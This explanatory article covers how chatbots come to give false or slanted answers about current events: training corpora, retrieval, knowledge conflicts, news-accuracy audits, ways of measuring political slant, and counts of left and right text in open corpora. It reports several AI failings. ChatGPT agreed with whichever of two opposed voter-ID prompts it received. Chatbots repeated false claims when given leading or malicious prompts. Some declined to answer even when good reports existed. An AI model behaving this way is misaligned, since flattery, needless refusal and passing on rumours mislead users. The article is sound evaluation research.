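# Why language models give false or slanted answers about current events

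## How a chatbot answers a question about the news

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) or Grok (xAI). Each of these runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue any text it is given, and each can also search the web. When people ask chatbots about elections, wars and parliamentary votes, some of the answers are false and some favour one party or government. These faults can arise at different steps in producing an answer, and a user who sees only the answer may be unable to tell which step went wrong.

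The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. These numbers come from the institute's annual *Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026), which used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

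Haner (2026) of the Pew Research Center reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, finds no such rise for the US or the UK in the Reuters Institute's data. This may be because the Reuters Institute counts weekly use, while most of the growth Pew found was among people who get news from chatbots "sometimes" or "rarely". The share who do so often rose only from 2% to 3%. Even fewer US adults, 8%, turned to chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

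In 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that fewer than half of the people who used chatbots for news always or often clicked through to the original source (4% of all people, compared with the 9% who used chatbots for news). Across 45 markets, a third of users said they ask the chatbot itself whether a news source is reliable.

### From the training corpus to the written answer

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot on a Wednesday morning, "Did parliament pass the pension bill yesterday?" On Tuesday the lower house passed the bill by 240 votes to 210, and the upper house votes next month. The bill raises the pension age from 65 to 67 and also raises the minimum pension. The governing party promised it at the last election, and unions have marched against it. A good answer would briefly say that the lower house passed the bill, but that it is not law because the upper house has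 yet to vote.

The process that produced that answer began months or years before the vote, when the developer collected documents, mostly from the web, into a training corpus. Developers filter the corpus to remove duplicates and harmful material. If the filtered corpus contains far more text from one side of the pension debate than from the other, every later stage starts from that imbalance.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model receives passages from the corpus and, at each point, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). When the prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The resulting base model contains tendencies to continue text in certain ways rather than a table of facts. After "The pension age is", for example, the token "65" becomes likely because many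 documents continued that way. Pre-training favours likely text over true text, so the model can learn an error that thousands of documents repeat as firmly as a fact. A full run takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips, so no developer repeats it every night to add the day's news. The corpus ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and Tuesday's vote falls after it.

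A base model given the pension question might well continue with more questions, as a quiz page would. Fine-tuning, which covers all training after pre-training, makes it answer instead. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, and then commonly on comparisons, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better. This training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. If the judges prefer a confident "yes" to a more precise "the lower house did", or one description of pension reform to another, the model will learn that preference.

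When the user sends the question, the company's software puts its own text, called the system prompt, in front of it. The user usually does not see this text, which can set the tone of the answers, describe the available tools and give instructions about recent events. Most companies keep their system prompts private. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on same-day news and compared the two system prompts that were public. xAI's prompt for Grok contained the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff". Anthropic's prompt for Claude named a cutoff date and told the model to warn users that it often cannot know about later events. A line like Grok's could encourage the model to answer a question about Tuesday's vote from memory, without a warning. Suzgun and colleagues do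 not claim that it does, and the effect is hard to isolate because the products also differ in their training text, search index and ranking of sources.

Next, the system may run a search. In many products, the model's output determines whether it does. Fine-tuning has made the model likely to respond to some questions with a search request in a fixed format, which ordinary software then carries out. Some products also let the user switch search on or off. Without a search, the chatbot can draw only on text from before the cutoff, and it may describe last year's pension bill as if it were this year's.

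If the chatbot does run a search, a search engine ranks pages for a query such as "pension bill vote parliament", and software copies text from some of them into the prompt alongside the question. This step is called retrieval. The top page may be about last week's committee vote rather than the vote in parliament. If little or no reliable text exists on the topic, a situation known as a data void, the only page available may come from a site that made the story up. A false premise in the user's question can also misdirect the search. If someone asks why parliament rejected the bill, the chatbot may look for reasons even though parliament never rejected it.

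Finally, the model writes its answer one token at a time, based on the system prompt, the question and the retrieved pages. Many current models first produce intermediate reasoning and may search again based on it. Even with the right article in the prompt, the model can turn "the lower house passed the bill" into "parliament passed the bill". Small words carry much of the meaning in a report of a vote. The errors that Suzgun and colleagues collected include answers that lost the difference between "proposed" and "enacted", and answers that confused the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it.

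### Stored in the weights or read at the moment of answering

Most experiments on chatbots and news rest on one distinction, which a line of notation makes exact. A model with weights $\theta$ assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability

$$P_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is everything in the prompt. Information about the pension bill can therefore come from two places. It can sit in $\theta$, which training fixed before the conversation began and which is the same for every user of that model. Or it can sit in $x$, which is new with every question. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the field's usual names, parametric knowledge for the first and contextual knowledge for the second.

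A better search result can replace a bad page in $x$, but correcting a bad fact in $\theta$ requires training the model further, which is expensive, or editing the weights directly, which Augenstein warns can unintentionally change other facts.

Removing web search from a chatbot and measuring what changes, an experiment called an ablation, gives a rough idea of how much search and the model's stored knowledge each contribute. Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots five-option questions about same-day news from the US and Canada, once with web search and once without. The chatbots answered 89–97% correctly with search and 51–61% without it, where blind guessing would score 20%. None of the models could have stored that day's events. But news events usually continue older stories, so a model trained on years of pension coverage can guess that a government with a majority passed its pension bill.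 Some of the correct answers were probably luck as well. A correct answer about recent news therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot read any coverage of it.

Harder cases arise when the weights and the prompt disagree. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that final has Argentina as champions in its weights, and it can get Spain's win only from the prompt.

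Their experiment uses a cruder conflict. The prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" counts as an answer from memory and "London" as an answer from the prompt. They built 47,299 prompts of this kind about capitals, added smaller sets on subjects such as company founders and official languages, and tested 31 models:

- On the capitals, the models gave the memorised answer about 30% of the time on average. Larger models tended to hold to memory more.
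- When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated the false claim, all 31 models moved towards it.
- The wording of the question could matter enormously. In one model, a switch from the plain question to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.
- Fine-tuning pulled in different directions. It moved the Qwen3 models towards the prompt and the Instruct versions of the Ministral-3 models towards memory.

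This is good evidence against any simple rule that models answer from memory, or that they answer from the text they are given. It is weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, because the largest model in the experiment has 32 billion weights and a real search is unlikely to return a page that puts Poland's capital in London. Augenstein argues more generally that artificial tests overstate the effect of conflicts between memory and prompt, because such conflicts are rare in pages that real searches return. The errors on same-day news fit that view. When Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort 1,497 errors by cause, the models classified only 123 as a chatbot overriding retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Far more began with a search that found the wrong page or nothing useful.

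News is still a particular concern. Augenstein separates static facts, which have one answer, from temporal facts, which change over time (whether the pension bill has passed), and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint (whether the bill is fair). The training data may contain contradictory versions of temporal and disputable facts, so what the model has learned can conflict even before it searches. In tests that Augenstein's group published in 2024, altered text in the prompt swayed models most easily on static facts and least easily on changing ones. News readers need the reverse, a model whose answer changes readily when there is a new prime minister but not when a text misstates the capital of Poland. The models tested are now old, and the size of the effect in current chatbots is an open question.

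Correct text in the prompt usually helps, but not always. *KScope* (2025), which presents a framework for classifying what a model knows about a question, reports that supporting text raised the share of consistently correct answers for every model and dataset tested. On some datasets, however, certain small models guessed at random more often when they had the text, probably because the passages were long.

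Training a model to always defer to the prompt would also be unsafe. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that the deference that lets a model accept news of new world champions also lets it accept a planted falsehood.

### Four kinds of fault

Back to the pension bill, and to the ways in which an answer about it can fail.

The answer can be false, such as "No, the lower house rejected the bill," or out of date, such as "The bill is still in committee." The second answer was true last week, and the chatbot may have reproduced its source perfectly. Both answers are wrong on Wednesday morning, but correcting the second requires a newer source, while correcting the first may require a better one.

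An answer can also mislead by how it selects or words true statements. "The lower house voted to make people work two years longer, despite union protests" is accurate. So is "The lower house voted to raise the minimum pension, as the government had promised." Each describes only the half of the bill that suits one side. Slant is a consistent tilt towards one party, government or position, so a single answer like this does not establish it. A researcher has to ask many questions about the bills of several parties and see whether the answers keep favouring the same side.

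The fourth fault is leaving out important information or refusing to answer. "Yes, it passed by 240 votes to 210" leaves out the upper house, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the pension age has gone up. A chatbot can also decline to discuss the vote at all. If the search found nothing, "I could not find a report of the vote" is the best answer available, but declining is a fault when good reports are easy to find. Refusals are also a form of slant if the chatbot discusses one party's bills and regularly declines to discuss another's.

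An answer can be accurate but one-sided, like the one about working two years longer, or balanced but inaccurate, like this one: "The lower house rejected the bill yesterday. Supporters say the pension fund cannot afford longer retirements; opponents say manual workers would suffer most." It gives both sides about the same space but gets the result of the vote wrong. Someone who only measured the space given to each side would pass it, just as a fact-checker would pass the one-sided answer.

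## How false and slanted answers are measured

Published error rates for chatbots on news run from a few per cent to 90%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that many chatbots got over 90% of multiple-choice questions right in the test of same-day news by Suzgun and colleagues. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reported in May 2026 that chatbots' answers about US elections failed 90% of the time. Both figures can be correct because the two evaluations counted different faults in answers to different questions.

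### What counts as a failure

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, the same 30 questions. The results appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and the broadcasters asked them in 14 languages. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a judgement that the cited source does not contain.

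Forty-five percent of answers had at least one significant issue, or 81% if lesser issues are included. Significant sourcing issues were the most common (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Because sourcing counted, a true answer could fail for not linking to a source.

The study's published counts also give a rate for factual errors alone. Excluding quotations, which were checked separately, 17% of answers had factual errors serious enough to mislead a reader, another 31% had only minor inaccuracies, and about half had none. The same answers therefore support an error rate of 17%, 45%, 48% or 81%, depending on which problems are counted and how serious they must be. The ranking of the chatbots also depends on the measure. Gemini did worst by far overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers against 30–37% for the others, because 72% of its answers had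 serious sourcing problems. But it had the lowest rate of serious factual errors of the four, at 14%, while ChatGPT had the highest, at 20%.

Graders probably judge answers differently too, even with shared instructions. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) puts the rate of significant issues at 53% for the German broadcaster DW. The BBC's rate was 37%, though both broadcasters asked their questions in English and tested the same four products. The BBC figure includes some extra questions, so graders may not explain the whole gap. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome because they want AI companies to credit and link to their work. Their project teams re-checked every issue a journalist had marked as significant, which removes false alarms but does not find errors the journalist missed.

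*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examined answers to voting questions before the 2026 US midterms. Its results show a similar spread within one set of answers, depending on which faults are counted. Of the answers to general questions in English, 29% were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Only 6% were inaccurate, while another 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete or unclear.

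Forum AI's 90% failure rate for election answers is the extreme case of counting different faults together. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes putting 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which gave 12,542 answers. An election answer failed if it contained a factual error, leaned towards a party or cited a poor source, such as a foreign state-controlled outlet. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. More than half of all the election answers therefore failed only because of party lean, poor sourcing or both.

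Even the accuracy figure depends on a strict rule, that a single error fails the whole answer. Suppose an answer makes $n$ checkable statements and each has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 2%, an answer with 5 statements fails about 10% of the time and an answer with 20 statements fails about 33% of the time. Across all topics, Forum AI found at least one error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Some of that gap could come from differences in length or detail rather than reliability. Many of the errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars.

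Forum AI graded this many answers with model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Former officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both US parties set the criteria, and the company adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. The judges still disagreed with that consensus 14% of the time, which is higher than ChatGPT's entire error rate. Wrong verdicts in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but the judges' errors might mostly run in one direction. The experts' consensus is also an imperfect standard. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* acknowledges that reasonable experts can apply the same criteria in good faith and reach different conclusions.

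### Which questions, and which version of the product

In the EBU and BBC study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The average would have been much lower with more questions like the World Cup one. The broadcasters did not try to provoke mistakes, and they chose questions on which most of them had published something, so the chatbots usually had good material to find.

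NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly audits chatbots using harder cases. It takes false claims spreading online and asks each chatbot about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and with a request from someone who wants to spread it. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes the June 2025 round, in which 11 chatbots gave 330 answers. One claim was that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. The British newspaper *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site had also carried it, so a chatbot that relied on established outlets could still repeat the claim.

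NewsGuard's best-known result, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), is that the share of chatbot answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, refusals and other non-answers fell from 31% to zero, and answers that debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65%. If non-answers count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved overall therefore depends on how bad one thinks a refusal is.

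The yearly comparison also compares only two months. The rate was 28% in June 2025 and, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), 20% in July. It then rose 15 points in August, almost as much as over the whole year. Each round uses new claims, and some are harder to check than others. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at more than 28%, across 11 chatbots and 10 claims.

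Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable. Euronews (2025) reports that in August 2025 they ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Pi, Inflection AI's chatbot. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* notes that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% in a year. If each chatbot received 30 prompts, as in the June round, the increase would be from two false answers to five.

Critics object that leading and malicious prompts are designed to produce falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some users have an agenda and some propagandists use chatbots to write their material. Another complaint is that other people cannot reproduce NewsGuard's results. NewsGuard answers that it tests claims in the month they spread. By the time someone repeats the test, fact-checks have appeared and the companies have changed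 their models.

Both answers are reasonable, and they support treating the audit as a fair test of how well chatbots resist misuse and fresh rumours. But every prompt concerns a claim already known to be false, and two thirds of the prompts either assume the claim is true or ask for help spreading it. The 35% is therefore not the rate of false answers to ordinary questions about the news. Separate rates for the three kinds of prompt would settle much of the dispute. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it supplies data for use in AI guardrails.

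Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, also asked chatbots about fake images and false claims in circulation, and recorded 39 major errors over five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer when asked again days later, often citing Full Fact's own article. This supports NewsGuard's point about timing. Others still gave misinformation after Full Fact had published its check. Like NewsGuard, Full Fact started from known falsehoods, so its count is weak evidence of how often chatbots get news wrong in general.

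The products tested can also change. The BBC ran an earlier round of its own in December 2024, and the BBC's rate of significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between that round and the second. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger. By the time the second round's results came out in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

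Companies do not announce every change to their models. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, sent over 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The answers drifted slowly and sometimes shifted abruptly, and not every shift matched a public update. A two-week audit may therefore end on a different system from the one it started with.

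Small features of a test can also affect its results. Unlike ordinary users, the broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible" and lifted any blocks that kept AI companies off their sites. The request could have led a chatbot to credit a broadcaster with something it never published, which the graders would have marked as a sourcing failure.

### Compared with what?

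To judge whether another source would be more reliable than a chatbot, readers need error rates for both. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, is unusual in comparing chatbots with search engines. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All six chatbots rejected the false premise.

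NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots' answers met all three conditions about three quarters of the time. An answer that met only some counted as muddled. Meta AI, for instance, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph.

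NPR used a looser standard to compare chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their links failed more often than the links did.

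This rule makes it easy for search engines to pass, since one good link among several bad ones is enough, even if the user never opens it. That makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. But NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 narratives, so the test gives little evidence about rumours that nobody has checked yet. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

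NewsGuard's own audit in July 2025 had also found a debunking rate of 75%, which NewsGuard reported as a 25% fail rate. NPR wrote in its headline that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". The tone differs largely because NPR had search engines to compare them with. The two tests used different claims and partly different prompts, so they do not show that the chatbots' performance stayed the same for a year.

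### Measuring slant

A fact-checker can check an answer about a vote against the official record. No such record exists for slant, so researchers have to choose a standard, and each standard has its own weakness.

One way to measure slant is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular example, has 62 statements with four possible replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and converts the replies into positions on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. Chatbots often decline to choose, so researchers add an instruction that forces them to. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that the replies changed when they reworded that instruction, paraphrased the statements or let the models answer freely. A questionnaire score may reflect the researcher's wording as much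 as the model, and few people ask a chatbot for news by giving it a questionnaire.

Cen and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to infer what models predicted about the 2024 election. Many models refused to forecast the winner, but they would estimate how different groups of voters would answer exit-poll questions. In simplified form, suppose a model puts support for some policy at $h$ among Harris voters, $t$ among Trump voters and $a$ among all voters. Its implied Harris share $w$ then follows from

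$$a = wh + (1-w)t.$$

If a model gives 80% for Harris voters, 30% for Trump voters and 50% overall, its figures imply that Harris gets 40% of the vote. A model with a single forecast would imply roughly the same share on every question. The models instead implied a Harris win on some questions and a Trump win on others.

Mirrored prompts come closer to real use. The researcher sends the same request from two opposing sides and compares the answers. Forum AI used the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it got, which is sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). A researcher who used only one of the two prompts could have mistaken that agreement for a political position.

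Treating opposing prompts equally is not always right. The claim that an election was stolen and the claim that it was fair should get different answers if the evidence favours one of them. Someone has to decide which pairs of prompts are matters of opinion, and that decision can also be slanted.

Forum AI's judges also marked the direction of every answer that failed its neutrality check, almost a quarter of the total. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. In one answer, ChatGPT named Donald Trump as "the clearest top case" of political corruption. In another, Grok attributed women's lower rate of entry into tech mostly to differences in interests and "cognitive profiles". These ratios show which way each chatbot's failures lean, but not how often it fails. A chatbot with 16 left-leaning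 failures and one right-leaning failure in a thousand answers would have the same ratio as one with 160 and 10.

Another method shows a person or a model judge two answers to the same question and asks which leans further left. A common way to turn many such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each chatbot has a score $s$ and

$$P(A \text{ judged further left than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

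People find it easier to compare two answers than to rate one on a scale, so comparisons tend to give more consistent results. But the formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The method can therefore rank chatbots from left to right without showing where the centre is. If all of them lean left, the least left-leaning still ranks furthest right. Using language models as judges introduces further errors. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that these judges can favour an answer because of its position in the pair or its length.

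Researchers can try to locate the political centre by having users of different parties rate models' answers. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, although Republicans saw a stronger lean. Agreement across parties is better evidence of slant than complaints from one side, but it is still evidence about perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to people who dislike the facts in it. The centre also varies by country, so an answer that looks left-wing to Americans might look moderate in Norway.

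Whichever method they use, researchers also have to decide how much to tell the chatbot about the user. When Cen and colleagues added lines such as "I am a Democrat" to their questions, every model changed its answers to some degree. Tests that never mention the user's politics can't measure this effect.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an evaluation of political bias in their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A language model scores each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and declining to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors,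 and that strongly worded liberal prompts biased answers more than conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias, while Forum AI found that almost a quarter of answers were not neutral. Much of the gap arises because OpenAI's figure is a share of all ChatGPT traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, whereas Forum AI chose prompts about the news. OpenAI's evaluation also left out web search, so it could not detect slant that comes from the choice of sources.

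Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. Its main score is the share of pairs in which the model helped both sides equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%).

Each company wrote its own definition of bias, chose the prompts and used one of its own models as the judge. A judge that shares the slant of the model it grades may grade slanted answers as neutral. Anthropic partly addressed this by repeating the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5, whose verdicts usually matched Claude's, and by publishing the prompts and grading method for others to use. Agreement between the two judges is limited evidence, since both could miss the same slant. Anthropic's result is also compatible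 with Forum AI's later finding about the direction of Claude's failures, because a model can treat both sides equally in 94% of pairs and still favour the same side in most of the rest.

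## The political make-up of training text

When Forum AI's judges found slant in an answer from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the answer usually leaned left by American standards. One possible explanation is that the models' training text also leans left. The companies that make these models do not publish that text, so researchers test the idea on open models, whose developers have released both the weights and the training text.

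### How a page gets into the corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a handful of people at a small California nonprofit have been building since 2008 (Baack, 2024, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*). The archive exceeds 9.5 petabytes, but its main crawl engineer told the Mozilla Foundation that it covers only a "very, very small" part of the web. A crawler follows links, so it tends to find well-linked sites and miss obscure ones. It also can't read pages behind a paywall. The corpus may therefore include blogs that argue about a newspaper's coverage of a pension bill but not the coverage itself, if the newspaper charges for it.

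Software then extracts the main text of each page and removes menus, advertisements and code. If it also removes the word "Opinion" above a column, the column looks like a news report in every later step. The next step removes duplicates. It may reduce a news agency's report that 300 papers reprinted to a single copy, but it keeps 300 blog posts that make the same argument in different words. A language filter drops pages in unwanted languages, so an English-only corpus covers French pension reform mainly through English-speaking writers' interpretations of it.

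*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple cleaning rules and the removal of duplicates cut a pool of 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion. The remaining text came from about 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million smaller sites, far too many to review by hand.

Developers leave the final choice of training documents to quality filters, small models that score each document. One popular filter, FineWeb-Edu, estimates how educational a page is. Another, DCLM-fasttext, gives higher scores to text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Wettig and colleagues sorted documents into 24 topics and 24 formats and found that both filters unintentionally changed the mix. Developers can also adjust the mix on purpose, usually to raise benchmark scores. The best mix for an exam-style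 test contained much more science and technology, while the best mix for a test of common sense contained more tutorials and more text about hobbies. Neither test measures political balance, so a filter could tilt the politics of a corpus without developers noticing.

There is little direct evidence of such a tilt, but filters do treat kinds of text and author differently. *AboutMe* (2024) used the descriptions that people and organisations give of themselves on their websites, and found that most filters scored individuals higher than organisations with the same interests. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reports that high-quality news articles on sensitive topics can score as toxic, so filters against toxic language can remove serious journalism.

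Which outlets remain in a corpus matters because they write about the same people differently. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a cleaned corpus that Google made from Common Crawl. The gap in sentiment between passages mentioning "Jewish" and passages mentioning "Arab" was 7.5% in the whole corpus, 4.5% in its *New York Times* articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles. Governments also affect the supply of text through state-controlled media. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigate this influence in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

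### Counting left and right

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of political text in open corpora, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They examined the training text of three model families: OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They drew random samples, usually of 200,000 documents, and had a language model label each document left, right or neutral. "Neutral" included all non-political text, such as recipes and product pages.

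The 2025 version of the study, which used OLMo 2, produced these counts:

| Dataset | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training Falcon 2 | 200,000 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pre-training Pythia | 200,000 | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.6 |
| Dolma | Pre-training OLMo 2 | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Last part of OLMo 2's pre-training | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
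| SFT-Mix | Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on example replies | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| DPO-Mix | Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on preferences | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

The count for RefinedWeb was 6,089 left-leaning documents and 2,676 right-leaning ones, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Political text of either kind made up only 4–7% of the pre-training samples and about 2% of the fine-tuning samples. The highest ratio in the table is based on only 242 right-leaning documents.

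A 2026 revision replaced OLMo 2 with OLMo 3 and used a new classifier. Left-leaning documents still outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios of 1.66 to 6.28, but the ratio evidently depends on the data and on who or what labels it.

Some of the documents counted as left-leaning may be neutral ones that the classifier got wrong. Ceron and colleagues tested the 2025 classifier, Meta's Llama 3.1, on American news articles that people had already labelled. It classified 14.1% of the neutral articles as left and 5.5% as right, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. That is close to the left-to-right ratios for the four pre-training datasets. The error rate must be much lower on recipes and product pages than on news, or far more of the corpus would have been classified as left. But more than nine in ten documents are neutral, so even a small error rate could account for a good part of the left-leaning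 total.

The revision combines two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, and their errors push the other way. Used alone, each model found only half of the left-leaning articles in the test set but about 70% of the right-leaning ones. The models' instructions also list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's ordinary legal name in the United States. The models could therefore treat the term as a sign of left-wing politics even in a neutral guide to inheritance law.

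Counting outlets avoids some of these problems. Ceron and colleagues looked for documents from 94 popular American news sites, which they had classed as left- or right-leaning based on articles that people had rated. In RefinedWeb, 86% of the documents from these sites came from left-leaning ones, but 74 of the 94 sites were left-leaning. With the two groups weighted equally in the 2025 version of their paper, the left-leaning share of RefinedWeb fell to 62%, and the share was between 59% and 65% in the three corpora that record where their documents came from.

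Left-leaning and right-leaning text also tends to come from different kinds of sources. The largest sources of left-leaning text in OLMo 2's corpora were *The Guardian* and HuffPost, while more of the right-leaning text came from blogs. In Dolma, leading news outlets among the top sources supplied 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones. In Dolmino, which went through stricter quality filtering, the figures were 14% and 1%. Filtering could explain the wider gap if it keeps established newspapers and fewer of those in the pool are conservative, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. A model trained on such text might learn the left's case for a pension bill from edited reporting and the right's case from blog posts.

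### Do the answers follow the text?

To compare the text with the models' answers, Ceron and colleagues gave each dataset a stance score on eight policy issues. A language model read the documents labelled left or right and decided whether each supported or opposed a policy. If $S$ documents support it and $O$ oppose it, the score is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

which runs from −1 (all oppose) to 1 (all support). In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the score is 622 / 1,056, or 0.59. On restricting migration the count was 234 to 280, which gives −0.09, close to an even split. Neutral documents drop out of the formula, and so does the amount of text: eight documents against two would score about the same as eight hundred against two hundred.

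The models answered 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. One statement, for example, proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement appeared in six wordings with 12 different instructions, and the models answered every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The researchers used the same kind of formula to score agreement and disagreement. They then averaged the scores over the statements on each issue, giving more weight to statements that a model answered consistently.

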